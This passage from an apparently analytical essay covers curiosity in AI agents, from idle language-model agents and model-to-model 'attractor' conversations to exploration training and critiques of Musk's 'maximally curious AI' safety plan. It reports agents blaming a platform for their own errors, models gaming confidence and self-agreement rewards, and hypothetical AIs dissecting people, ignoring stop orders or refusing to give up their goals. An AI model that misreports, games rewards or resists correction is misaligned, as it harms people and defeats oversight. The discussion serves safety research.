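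AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in which agents chose their own activities. Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed a newsletter of eight articles, but the agents spent most of the week documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. (Another model wrote the page's summary, and the page warns that it may contain errors.) AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers a later free week, in which the agents made generative art, news digests and bots, and again blamed the platform for their own errors.

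These agents mostly produced things, and so did the Claude models among them, though Claude models had leaned towards introspection in Szeider's runs. This may be because a computer offers more to do than a memory store does. But the organisers had also asked the agents to pick a goal and pursue it, which is a task of a sort. The December 2025 instruction, as quoted in AI Digest (2025), even asked each agent to choose something entirely new instead of continuing its previous goal. The organisers call such events "existence proofs", which seems right, because they show what agents can do with a free week but not how often they would do it.

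Agents given free time on the open internet also use other people's systems. AI Digest (2026) reports that during a week of self-chosen goals in February 2026, the agents learned that the code-sharing site GitHub had shadowbanned several of their accounts, hiding them from other users. Several uploads that the agents believed had succeeded had also failed without warning.

### Models left to talk to each other

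Anthropic has the most data on models without a task, which it collected by letting two copies of a model talk to each other. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on pre-release tests, describes giving the copies minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

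Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The behaviour also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or role in those tests.

Copies of Claude Opus 4 reached the blissful later stages only when they couldn't end the conversation. When Anthropic let them end it, they did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other. The same model played 2048 in the AI Village. Its behaviour without a task changes with its tools, who else is present and whether it can leave, so it can't be summed up as a single tendency.

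It changes with each generation of models as well. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models:

| Model | Common subject | Common ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
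| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end (55%) |

Anthropic found no bliss endings in Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards. But *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches the bliss state within the first half of a conversation and stays there, as do models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The results may conflict partly because the definitions differ. *Worldviews* counts two final phases as bliss, one of which, "symbolic compression", might well include the bare emoji exchanges that Anthropic counts separately. The prompts may differ too.

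There is better agreement that models have characteristic end states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and mapped their replies to points, with similar texts close together. The conversations started in the same region and then separated by model. The mean squared distance from each model's final replies to those of the nearest other model was between 1.5 and 4.1 times the mean squared distance to their own average. Two completely overlapping groups with the same spread would score 2, so the models with the lowest figures may not have been clearly separate. The copies were given a topic, so they did have a task, but the pattern remained when Ko and Geiping replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with a neutral one.

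OpenAI's models seem inclined to build things even when there is nothing to build. The blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* gives an example that fits Szeider's results. Two copies of GPT-5.2, asked to talk about anything, ended up drafting successive versions of a "Growth Contract", each asking the other for details that neither had.

Ko and Geiping mention that attractors may arise because each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, thirty replies would multiply the effusiveness by about 17. A bias too small to notice in a single answer could therefore dominate the conversation.

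Anthropic also saw little sign of a hidden goal in these conversations. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but the structure faded within a few turns, and the models then tried to finish or fell into loops with no apparent purpose. Mythos Preview did sustain longer projects when a user repeatedly sent only "hi". After about seven confused turns, it typically began a story or a mock newsletter, which it elaborated for 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". A human was still answering each time, so this behaviour is closer to responding to a user than to acting alone.

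### Teaching a model to look around first

None of these observations isolates the effect of training, because the models differ in many ways. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Look Before You Leap* by training the same small models in different ways and then giving them the same prompt. They used three simulated worlds described in text: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each world, they extracted a checklist of places, objects and possible actions from the software. They told the agents only to explore, and measured how much of the checklist the agents discovered within 100 steps.

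Qwen3-4B, a small open model, discovered 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after ordinary training on tasks. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5%, so not all language models have this weakness.

In one simulated bedroom, the task-trained agent read the description of the room, output "done" and stopped without discovering anything on the list. An agent that had also trained on exploration spent 49 steps there and discovered 87% of it. This agent picked up a book and learned by trial that it could carry only one object at a time.

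Stopping at once is a sensible default because it uses almost no resources, breaks nothing and leaves the agent free for the next instruction. But nobody had trained the agent to be cautious, and it may have said "done" only because it had nothing to do next. When agents with the same kind of training failed at a task, 63% of their actions were repeats, compared with 25% for agents that had also trained on exploration.

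To teach exploration, Ye and colleagues mixed ordinary tasks with practice runs that rewarded the agent for the share of the checklist it discovered. When trained on five tasks for every practice run, Qwen3-4B succeeded at 77.2% of tasks on average, and at 79.5% if it could explore first. When trained on tasks alone, it averaged 73.9% without exploring first and 73.5% with it. Exploring first helped only agents that explored well. It slightly lowered the success of the untrained small models, because they carried incomplete or misleading notes into the task.

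This reward is extrinsic, since the software calculates it from the state of the world. A noisy TV would add at most a few entries to the list, and the agent can earn no more reward once the list is complete. However, a designer has to decide in advance what is worth discovering. The agent also gets credit for actions such as heating and mixing, with no penalty for those it can't undo.

### Curiosity bonuses in reasoning training

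Other researchers have trained language models with rewards that really are intrinsic. The usual way to train a model on mathematics is to sample a group of attempts at each problem, score them and make the better ones more likely. In the method that Ye and colleagues also use, an attempt with reward R affects the update in proportion to

A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If eight attempts all fail, every R is 0 and so is every A. The model learns nothing from the problem, which is in effect a small reward-free region inside its training.

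Even a tiny bonus changes this, as in any reward-free region. Suppose four of the failed attempts earn a bonus of 0.001 and the other four earn 0.002. The mean is 0.0015 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so A is −1 for the first four and +1 for the rest, provided ε is much smaller than 0.0005. A would have the same values if four attempts had been wrong and four right.

Runpeng Dai and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to this kind of training in 2025. One part is the model's *perplexity* on its own answer, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. If the model gave the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. Unusual lines of reasoning therefore get a larger bonus than routine ones. Another part is the disagreement between several estimates of how well an answer will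 score. The bonus raised results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by about three points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

That gain is useful, but it depends on the reward for correctness. A model rewarded for perplexity alone would do best by writing gibberish, because random strings of tokens have a higher perplexity than any argument. This is a version of the noisy TV problem in which the model generates the noise itself.

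### Training on confidence alone

Some methods train models without using correct answers. In 2025 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded models for *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal for all tokens. With only four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score about 0.6 bits, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 3.0. The method did about as well on mathematics tests as training on correct answers, and it generalised better to writing code.

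This is surprising, because the score is the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong. The likely explanation is that a pretrained model tends to be more confident when it is right, so rewarding confidence brings out knowledge it already has. The reward contains no new information about mathematics, and there is no reason to expect the link between confidence and correctness to hold once the model is trained heavily to be confident.

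In 2025, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained a model using a related signal, agreement among its own answers. The model answered each question many times and received a reward when an answer matched the majority. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. With longer training its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to give the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "0" earns the reward for all eight of its eight attempts at a question, rather than for only five if five agree. Stopping training early avoids the collapse, but someone needs a set of correct answers to know when to stop.

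A reward for confidence or agreement is the opposite of a curiosity reward. Under it, Schmidhuber's agent that stays in the dark, where it can predict everything, would receive the maximum. Neither kind of reward is safe on its own, because a model rewarded for surprising itself can turn to noise, and one rewarded for agreeing with itself can start to ignore the question.

### What carries over from the curious game-players

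The clearest similarity between curiosity-driven agents and language-model agents is that both stay active without a reward to pursue. Both are also strongly influenced by their surroundings. A curious agent's behaviour depends on where the game's designer put variety, and a language model's depends on whether it has a computer, an operator or only a copy of itself to interact with.

Two models stuck in a loop of exchanging the same emoji are in about the most predictable situation possible, so prediction-error curiosity would drive them out of it. A noisy TV, by contrast, holds a curious agent's attention because it stays unpredictable. The models' outputs become their next inputs, which makes them look like an agent that produces its own novelty, but no novelty bonus sustains the loop.

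The models also don't seem to share the curious Atari agents' reluctance to stop. Those agents learned to avoid dying, and any agent that receives a steady positive bonus has a reason to keep going. Claude Opus 4 left its conversations after about seven turns when it could, and later models spent many turns trying to say goodbye. This evidence comes only from conversations, and a model with a long-running project and the tools to protect it might behave differently.

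A designer can find out what an idle agent will do more easily if it is a fixed model than if it is a curious agent. The designer can start a fixed model from the same text hundreds of times and count the results, whereas a curious agent changes with everything it sees. But the counts hold only for that model and set-up. Consciousness dominated 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and under 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement for every release and whenever the agent gets a new tool or persistent memory.

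## The claim that a maximally curious AI would protect humanity

Researchers usually make an agent curious to help it learn, but Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to keep people safe. When he presented his new AI company, xAI, in a live audio talk on Twitter in July 2023, he said he would have liked to pause work on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but didn't think a pause was realistic. The best safety plan he could think of was to make the AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, reports his argument that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than no humanity, and probably more interesting than all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined.

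No designer can specify what a superintelligence should do in every situation it might meet or create. Under Musk's plan, curiosity would determine its behaviour in the situations the designer didn't cover, as it does for an agent in a region without rewards, but everyone's lives would depend on the result.

### Four premises

Musk gave the argument in a few sentences. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

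1. Developers can make curiosity an AI's main goal.
2. An AI with this goal would find a world with people more interesting than one without them.
3. It would preserve what it finds interesting.
4. The people it preserved would fare well.

If all four are true, the AI protects humanity without anyone writing a moral code for it. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critique by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Musk's two reasons for seeing this as an advantage. First, whoever programs morality into an AI has to choose whose morality. Second, there is the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi. An AI that has learned exactly what counts as good has also learned the opposite, and a small disturbance might turn it from one to the other.

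Alexander shares the worry about building in one culture's morality but sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and in his experience it refused to praise Hitler even after praising a series of other historical figures. If goals flipped that easily, a curious AI could also come to prefer dull moon rocks to people.

Making an AI curious still requires a choice of values, because people differ in what fascinates them and someone has to decide what counts as interesting. When Zhang and colleagues wanted their agent to skip dull tasks in the game Crafter, they had to give a language model examples of what people find boring.

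### Musk's position in 2025 and 2026

Musk still makes the argument but is now more open about its limits. At the July 2025 launch of the chatbot Grok 4, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that he also said he would like to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly.

Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel questioned him on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He began with xAI's mission, which since 2023 has been to understand the universe. He argued that an AI can do this only if it exists, is curious and seeks the truth, since a deluded mind would only think that it understood. He said a curious AI would also want to see where humanity goes. He also said that people would not be able to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that his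 plan offered "only probabilities".

In October 2026 Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that truth-seeking and curiosity were still the most important safety principles, according to *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview on the news site Huxiu. He also wanted AI companies to let their main rivals test each new model for a week before its release, an outside check that the 2023 argument did not include.

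The biggest addition came in a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, in which Musk said he wanted AI to have what he called American values, such as freedom of action and thought. *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), an article on the site Freedom Bunker, quotes him as saying that these values "are not worldwide". According to Huxiu's translation of the interview, he also praised a proposal to have AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole.

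Musk's central claim about curiosity hasn't changed since 2023, but he no longer relies on it alone. He has chosen values that he says much of the world doesn't share, so he has to answer his own question about whose morality to use. A goal of maximising people's freedom of action is close to rewarding their empowerment, and both raise the question of whose options count.

### Can developers install curiosity?

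Alexander doubts that developers can give an AI any particular goal, including curiosity. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. A powerful AI with this goal might destroy the solar system, because an empty one leaves nothing to be unsure about. Or it may have become curious only about things that already exist, and might forbid people to have children because new people would complicate the world it is studying.

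Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations in July 2025, after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Musk said the problem lay deeper than the instructions, in the underlying model, and planned to train new versions on cleaner data.

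The episode shows that xAI could not reliably get the behaviour it wanted by instructing Grok to follow the evidence. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI gave the instruction in text and did not train Grok on a curiosity reward.

Musk proposes to solve the training problem by testing AI against reality. A rocket engine designed on false beliefs will blow up, so an AI rewarded for working engines has to get the physics right. Patel pointed out that such an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk replied that people already deceive each other all the time. He also wants tools that trace an AI's mistakes and attempted deceptions to their source inside the model, which would help if they worked.

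The claim that developers can install curiosity is easier to defend. A programmer can write a curiosity reward in a few lines of code, while nobody has a formula for human welfare. Such rewards are also useful. Random network distillation, for example, led agents through more than half the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge without using the game's score. One commenter on a post by Soares, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, expects powerful AIs to have a curiosity drive by default, because it adds to the reward signal and lets an AI improve its abilities through free play. On this view, developers would have to make an effort to leave it out.

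Another commenter disagrees. An animal has to learn everything within one lifetime, but a fleet of robots can pool its experience and copy what one robot has learned to all the others, so very simple random exploration may be enough. The evidence so far suggests that both views can be right, since a curiosity bonus helps a lot in some environments and hardly at all in others.

But the simple curiosity formulas that developers can install reward an AI for prediction errors, unfamiliar observations or improvements in its model, and none of them refers to people. Musk's argument requires a curiosity that ranks a human city above both television static and new puzzles, and no one has written a formula for that. The ease of adding a curiosity term is therefore no evidence that developers can install this kind.

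### More interesting than what?

Musk usually compares people with rocks, saying that Earth is more interesting than Mars because Mars is mostly rocks. But an AI that maximises interest would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Alexander asks whether it might prefer intelligent lizard-people, at least after studying humans for a thousand years. It might also find that fingerprint formation is the most complex thing about people, and so grow a trillion fingers in vats.

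Patel raised this objection with Musk, asking why the AI wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up only enough resources for a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all of them identical, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

Musk is right that the resources involved are small. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving people their share. But an agent with a single goal has no reason to give up even that unless people serve the goal better than any other use of the same light. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, also asks why the robots would have to be identical. If the AI values variety, it can build each one differently.

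### Which objections depend on the definition

Alexander has four other objections. An AI might find random noise more complex than people. It might lose interest once it had learned what it wanted to know. It might replace people with cheaper simulations. It might also experiment on them. How serious each objection is depends partly on what "curiosity" means:

| Objection | Surprisal | Novelty bonus | Information gain | Learning progress |
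| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It prefers noise to people | Yes | Yes, if the noise rarely repeats | No | No |
| It loses interest in people | Only in what it can predict | Gradually | Yes | Yes |
| It prefers simulations | Yes | Yes | Not if it is an ideal reasoner | Yes |
| It experiments on people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The objection about noise applies to an AI rewarded for surprisal, because even a perfect predictor receives an average reward equal to the entropy of whatever it watches. Rewarding information gain or learning progress solves this, but then the reward runs out as the AI learns. Musk could answer that humanity keeps changing, so it will always offer something new. That could plausibly hold for a long time, but for curiosity to protect humanity, the AI would need to keep learning more from people than from any other subject.

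Alexander wouldn't be surprised if most formal definitions of curiosity had a *superstimulus*, something that people would find very boring but that scores higher than anything they care about. Agents have already found several, including random pixels, textured walls and the boundary between two rooms.

In his simulation scenario, the AI dissects a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulates a huge number of people in contrived situations. An AI with limited computing power would learn from a simulation it had written, although an ideal information-seeker would learn nothing from one, just as it would learn nothing from its own delusion box. If simulating people took fewer resources than observing them, the limited AI might need very few real people.

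The objection about experiments applies to every definition in the table, because none of them includes the welfare of what the agent studies. Rewarding information gain may make the problem worse. Suppose an AI considers two theories equally likely, one that loneliness makes people ill and another that a third factor causes both loneliness and illness. If both theories predict the same pattern among people living ordinary lives, watching them yields no information. Isolating people chosen at random could yield up to 1 bit, because only the first theory predicts that this will make them ill, so an AI seeking information would isolate them.

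### Would it preserve what interests it?

Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. Something can be interesting because of what an observer learns by taking it apart.

The best defence of the claim is that a living system, unlike a dead one, keeps producing new things to learn. Musk told Isaacson that a human society spreading over several planets would be far richer in information than a dead universe. An AI driven to keep learning quickly would then have a reason to leave complex life alone.

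Whether a maximally curious AI would protect humanity depends on how patient it is and how quickly it runs out of things to learn by watching people. Suppose watching a community yields 10 units of learning a year, while taking everyone in it apart yields 500 units at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, watching is worth 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 units, so the AI leaves the community alone. At 0.95, watching is worth only 200, so the AI takes the community apart. Even at 0.99, it takes the community apart if the learning from watching shrinks by 2% a year, because watching is then worth only about 336.

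The AI could also dissect some members of the community and observe the rest. For example, if dissecting 100 of 10,000 members reveals nearly everything that dissection can teach, the AI can watch the other 9,900. The argument from living systems therefore supports preserving the species more strongly than it supports sparing any particular person.

The goal of understanding the universe has a different problem, because it could mean either learning as much as possible or having as little as possible left to learn. These two goals can require opposite actions. Mowshowitz points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Suppose a town has eight equally likely futures, or 3 bits of uncertainty. An AI rewarded for what it learns can earn 3 bits by letting the town develop and watching. If the AI is instead rewarded for having no uncertainty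 about the town, it can flatten the town and make its future certain immediately.

### Would the people it kept fare well?

Even an AI that always kept some people alive might not treat them well. Alexander mentions that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI could likewise decide to make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half suffering as a control group.

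Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way of producing truths. The AI could use the resources that sustain people for computers, telescopes or laboratories instead. Alexander imagines it taking Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. The argument assumes that the AI is powerful enough to rearrange the world and has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. Keeping people healthy would be efficient for an AI that still depended on them to run its power stations, but Musk's plan is meant for an AI that no longer needs them.

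A defender could reply that free people are more informative than captives because they do a wider range of things. This is probably true of the first few communities the AI studies, but the billionth comfortable life would probably teach it very little new. An AI that wanted variety would have a reason to make some lives very different, including by making them worse.

When Patel objected that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that people could have exterminated the chimpanzees but chose to set up protected zones. In the October interview, he expected a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees, setting boundaries and mostly leaving them alone. Chimpanzees have no say in where their boundaries run. Many of the people who protect them also care about them, so the reserves are poor evidence of how a curious AI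 without that concern would behave.

Seeking the truth wouldn't make an AI care about humanity either. Patel gave the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who made real discoveries while working for murderous governments. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system may not believe in it. That may explain why they cooperated, but it doesn't show that accurate beliefs about physics make anyone treat people well.

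In his December interview, Musk gave another reason for a superintelligence to keep people. *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), an article in IBTimes UK, reports that he doubts whether digital intelligence will be resilient and thinks humans could serve as a safeguard if it proves vulnerable. This would give the AI a practical reason to keep capable people around, whether or not it found them interesting, but only until it had a more reliable backup.

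### Investigating without being curious

In his post on curiosity, Soares argues that a capable AI needs to investigate what it doesn't understand, but could do so without valuing discovery for its own sake. He is replying to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to be curious because it couldn't learn without curiosity. If they were right, developers would not have to build curiosity in. Soares says they confuse three things: the enjoyment of discovery for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave animals, and the behaviour of investigating what one doesn't understand.

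Philosophers call a goal *terminal* if an agent values it for its own sake and *instrumental* if the agent pursues it as a means to something else. An agent can decide what to investigate instrumentally by calculating the *value of information*:

value of information = expected result of choosing after learning the answer − expected result of choosing now.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a 30-minute main road or a short cut over a bridge. The short cut takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, and the two are equally likely. That averages 35 minutes, so the robot should take the main road. If it could check the bridge first, it would take 10 minutes half the time and 30 otherwise, an average of 20. It is therefore worth spending up to 10 minutes on checking, even if the robot gets no reward for curiosity.

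Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to less obvious cases in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the book's supplement. A curious person may dig up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and find treasure. An AI could notice that such investigations sometimes turn up something valuable and adopt a policy of digging whenever it takes little effort. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, because it would then avoid wasting time on things like useless puzzle games. An AI that started out with a curiosity drive might even replace it with such a policy.

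That last suggestion fits poorly with another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They say that an AI whose only goal is to make titanium cubes would refuse to become an AI that pursues happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI whose only goal was to satisfy its curiosity would refuse to give that goal up. It is more plausible that an AI would replace its curiosity if curiosity were only one of several drives and got in the way of the others. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that an AI rewarded for exploring early in training may develop exploratory instincts, though they doubt that these would closely resemble human curiosity.

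The difference between instrumental and terminal curiosity matters a great deal when there is no extrinsic reward. If every action leads to the same return, information cannot improve the agent's choice, so the value of information is zero. An agent that investigates only as a means to a goal would then investigate nothing, unless it expected to have a task later, while a terminally curious agent would keep investigating.

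Musk's argument holds only if the AI's curiosity is terminal, meaning that it values learning for its own sake. An AI that studied people only to serve some other goal would have no further reason to keep them once it had the results. Soares adds that even an AI with a real curiosity drive could satisfy it more efficiently than by keeping humans around.

### What the argument would need

Musk's argument requires a definition of curiosity under which, for as long as the AI runs, living people rank above noise, manufactured puzzles, simulations and any beings the AI could create in their place. It also requires a training method that makes this kind of curiosity the AI's lasting goal, and a way to check that the AI hasn't learned a similar goal that produces the same behaviour in tests.

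A maximally curious AI could still harm people in order to learn from them. The argument therefore needs a limit on how the AI may satisfy its curiosity, such as a rule against experiments without consent. Curiosity can't supply this limit, because an AI can often learn more by breaking it. Someone would have to choose the rule on moral grounds and decide whose morality to use. The values of freedom that Musk has since added might provide the limit, but people's safety would then depend on those values restraining the AI's curiosity.

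Alexander proposes instead that we first build AI that follows orders. Its owner could then tell it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If the owner made curiosity the AI's final goal from the start, the AI would disregard the order to stop.

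## Permanent mistakes and more cautious defaults

An order to stop comes too late if the agent has already done something permanent. Most research on exploration avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's world is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Atari games come close, because a player who dies starts again at the opening screen. The real world isn't ergodic, since no policy leads from a broken vase back to a whole one. A *trap* is a group of states that an agent can enter but never leave.

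The assumption is reasonable because no learner can be guaranteed to do well in every world that might contain traps. Suppose an agent faces two levers. In one possible world, the left lever gives a reward at every later step and the right lever drops the agent into a pit permanently. In another, the levers are swapped. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before it pulls a lever, so whatever rule it uses, it has at least a 50% chance of ending up in the pit in at least one of them. If it could climb out, it would try the other lever, and the mistake would hardly matter in the long run. Aslanides calls traps central to many of the negative results about learning in general environments.

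In an ergodic world, it makes sense to be optimistic about anything untried, because the agent can go back if it turns out badly. Many exploration methods rely on this kind of optimism. One of them, *posterior sampling*, picks a possible world at random according to the agent's beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. If the agent can't rule out that a trap is the best place to be, it will sooner or later pick a world in which the trap is best. The forum post *computational complexity of rl with traps* calls such an agent "more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap given enough time".

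*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) compares the assumption of ergodicity with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm built for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but an algorithm built for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real world because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

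### Dancing with skulls

Game-playing agents with a novelty bonus seek out danger even without any traps. In Montezuma's Revenge, once agents had collected all the extrinsic reward they could reliably get, they would play with the moving skull and other lethal objects. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They also labelled the peaks in the bonus during one episode of Montezuma's Revenge. Eight came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life.

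If the attraction comes from how rare such moments are in the agent's experience, as the researchers suggest, it could be very strong. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1/√n in a place where it has spent n steps, and it has spent a million steps in a safe room and a thousand beside a skull. Its next step earns 0.001 in the room or about 0.032 beside the skull. If the skull kills the agent on one step in a hundred and the bonuses stay roughly constant, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the expected discounted return is about 1.6 for staying beside the skull and 0.1 for staying in the room.

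That calculation treats death as final, so even an agent with only one life would dance with the skull. In the game, the agent loses much less by dying. The bonus beside the skull fades to the level of the safe room only after another 999,000 steps there, by which time the agent would have died about 10,000 times.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that reward-seeking agents can't avoid disaster indefinitely if they are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, meaning every world a computer program could simulate. In the long run, such an agent does as well as it can from wherever it is. An agent in an inescapable pit meets this standard because it can't do any better there.

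The theorem also needs an assumption called *No Heaven*. If rewards and rescaled values both lie between 0 and 1, the assumption is that nothing the agent can do in its actual world brings a value approaching 1, which would require almost perfect rewards forever.

Under these assumptions, any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. E is *accessible* if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would bring about E with at least some fixed probability ε, and inaccessible otherwise.

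The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only seven times, although the situation for trying it keeps coming up. There is a computable world that behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth try, which then brings perfect rewards for ever.
2. The agent never makes the eighth try, so it would behave the same way in that other world. There, it would keep missing a value of 1, while No Heaven keeps its actual value below that. This contradicts the guarantee that it becomes optimal in every computable world, so it must try the plan infinitely often.
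3. If each try brings about E with probability at least ε, the chance of avoiding E through N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero. With ε at 1%, the chance of getting through a thousand tries is about 0.004%.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, but an agent covered by the theorem would have to jump to find out.

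The paper's title comes from choosing the agent's own destruction as E. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent that can no longer find a way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. E can be any event, including the agent injuring a bystander. A world where every reward is zero also satisfies No Heaven, so such an agent would keep trying everything in a reward-free region, in case one more attempt led to a reward.

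### Agents the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to Inq, the reward-seeker that explores in proportion to the information it expects to gain. A slightly weaker version covers BayesExp and an agent that uses posterior sampling, which become optimal only on average over time. The theorem doesn't apply to the game-playing agents with curiosity or novelty bonuses, because they have no guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable world.

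The theorem also does not apply to AIXI, the idealised reward-seeker, because AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. The right one gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the right button once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so it presses the left button from then on. Because it stops exploring, the agent may miss a larger reward, but it can also avoid a dangerous option.

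This caution depends on the agent judging the danger correctly. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that the more risk AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its world is safe. Suppose an agent thinks a corridor is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 1% chance of killing it on each pass. After surviving 100 passes, it is 73% sure that the corridor is harmless, and after 500 it is more than 99% sure. If the corridor is deadly, fewer than 1% of such agents survive 500 passes, but those that do will still be more than 99% sure that it is harmless.

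### Why an information-seeker avoids traps

A proof by Orseau and colleagues seems to contradict the theorem about curiosity. It shows that their information-seeking agent, which wants only to learn which world it is in, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explains the reasoning in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk. In a trap, the agent would observe the same thing whatever it did. An agent that wanted to predict its future perfectly might therefore jump in, but one that wants to learn would see no value in doing so.

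The two results are compatible because the agents have different goals. The agent in the theorem has to allow for the possibility, however unlikely, that one more try will bring perfect rewards for ever. An information-seeker isn't looking for such rewards. Once it knows what a plan does, it learns nothing from another try. It can also weigh what it would learn from a risky action against everything it could no longer learn if the action went wrong.

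Inq also explores to gain information, so it is less obvious why the theorem covers it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes its exploration as a series of "expeditions" of different lengths. At any step, the chance that Inq is following an expedition of length m is at most 1/(m(m + 1)), which is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/6 for a two-step one. Each expedition maximises only the information gained before it ends. Jumping into an unexplored pit can therefore be a very good one-step expedition, because the learning the agent gives up would all come later.

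Even an agent that truly seeks information may risk a permanent mistake. Suppose opening a hatch would teach the agent 1 bit but carries a 5% chance of trapping it for good. If it has 40 bits left to learn elsewhere, opening the hatch has an expected loss of 2 bits, so it leaves the hatch shut. If it has only 10 bits left, the expected loss is half a bit, so it opens the hatch. The agent therefore becomes more reckless as it runs out of other things to learn. It also can't avoid a trap that it has no reason to suspect.

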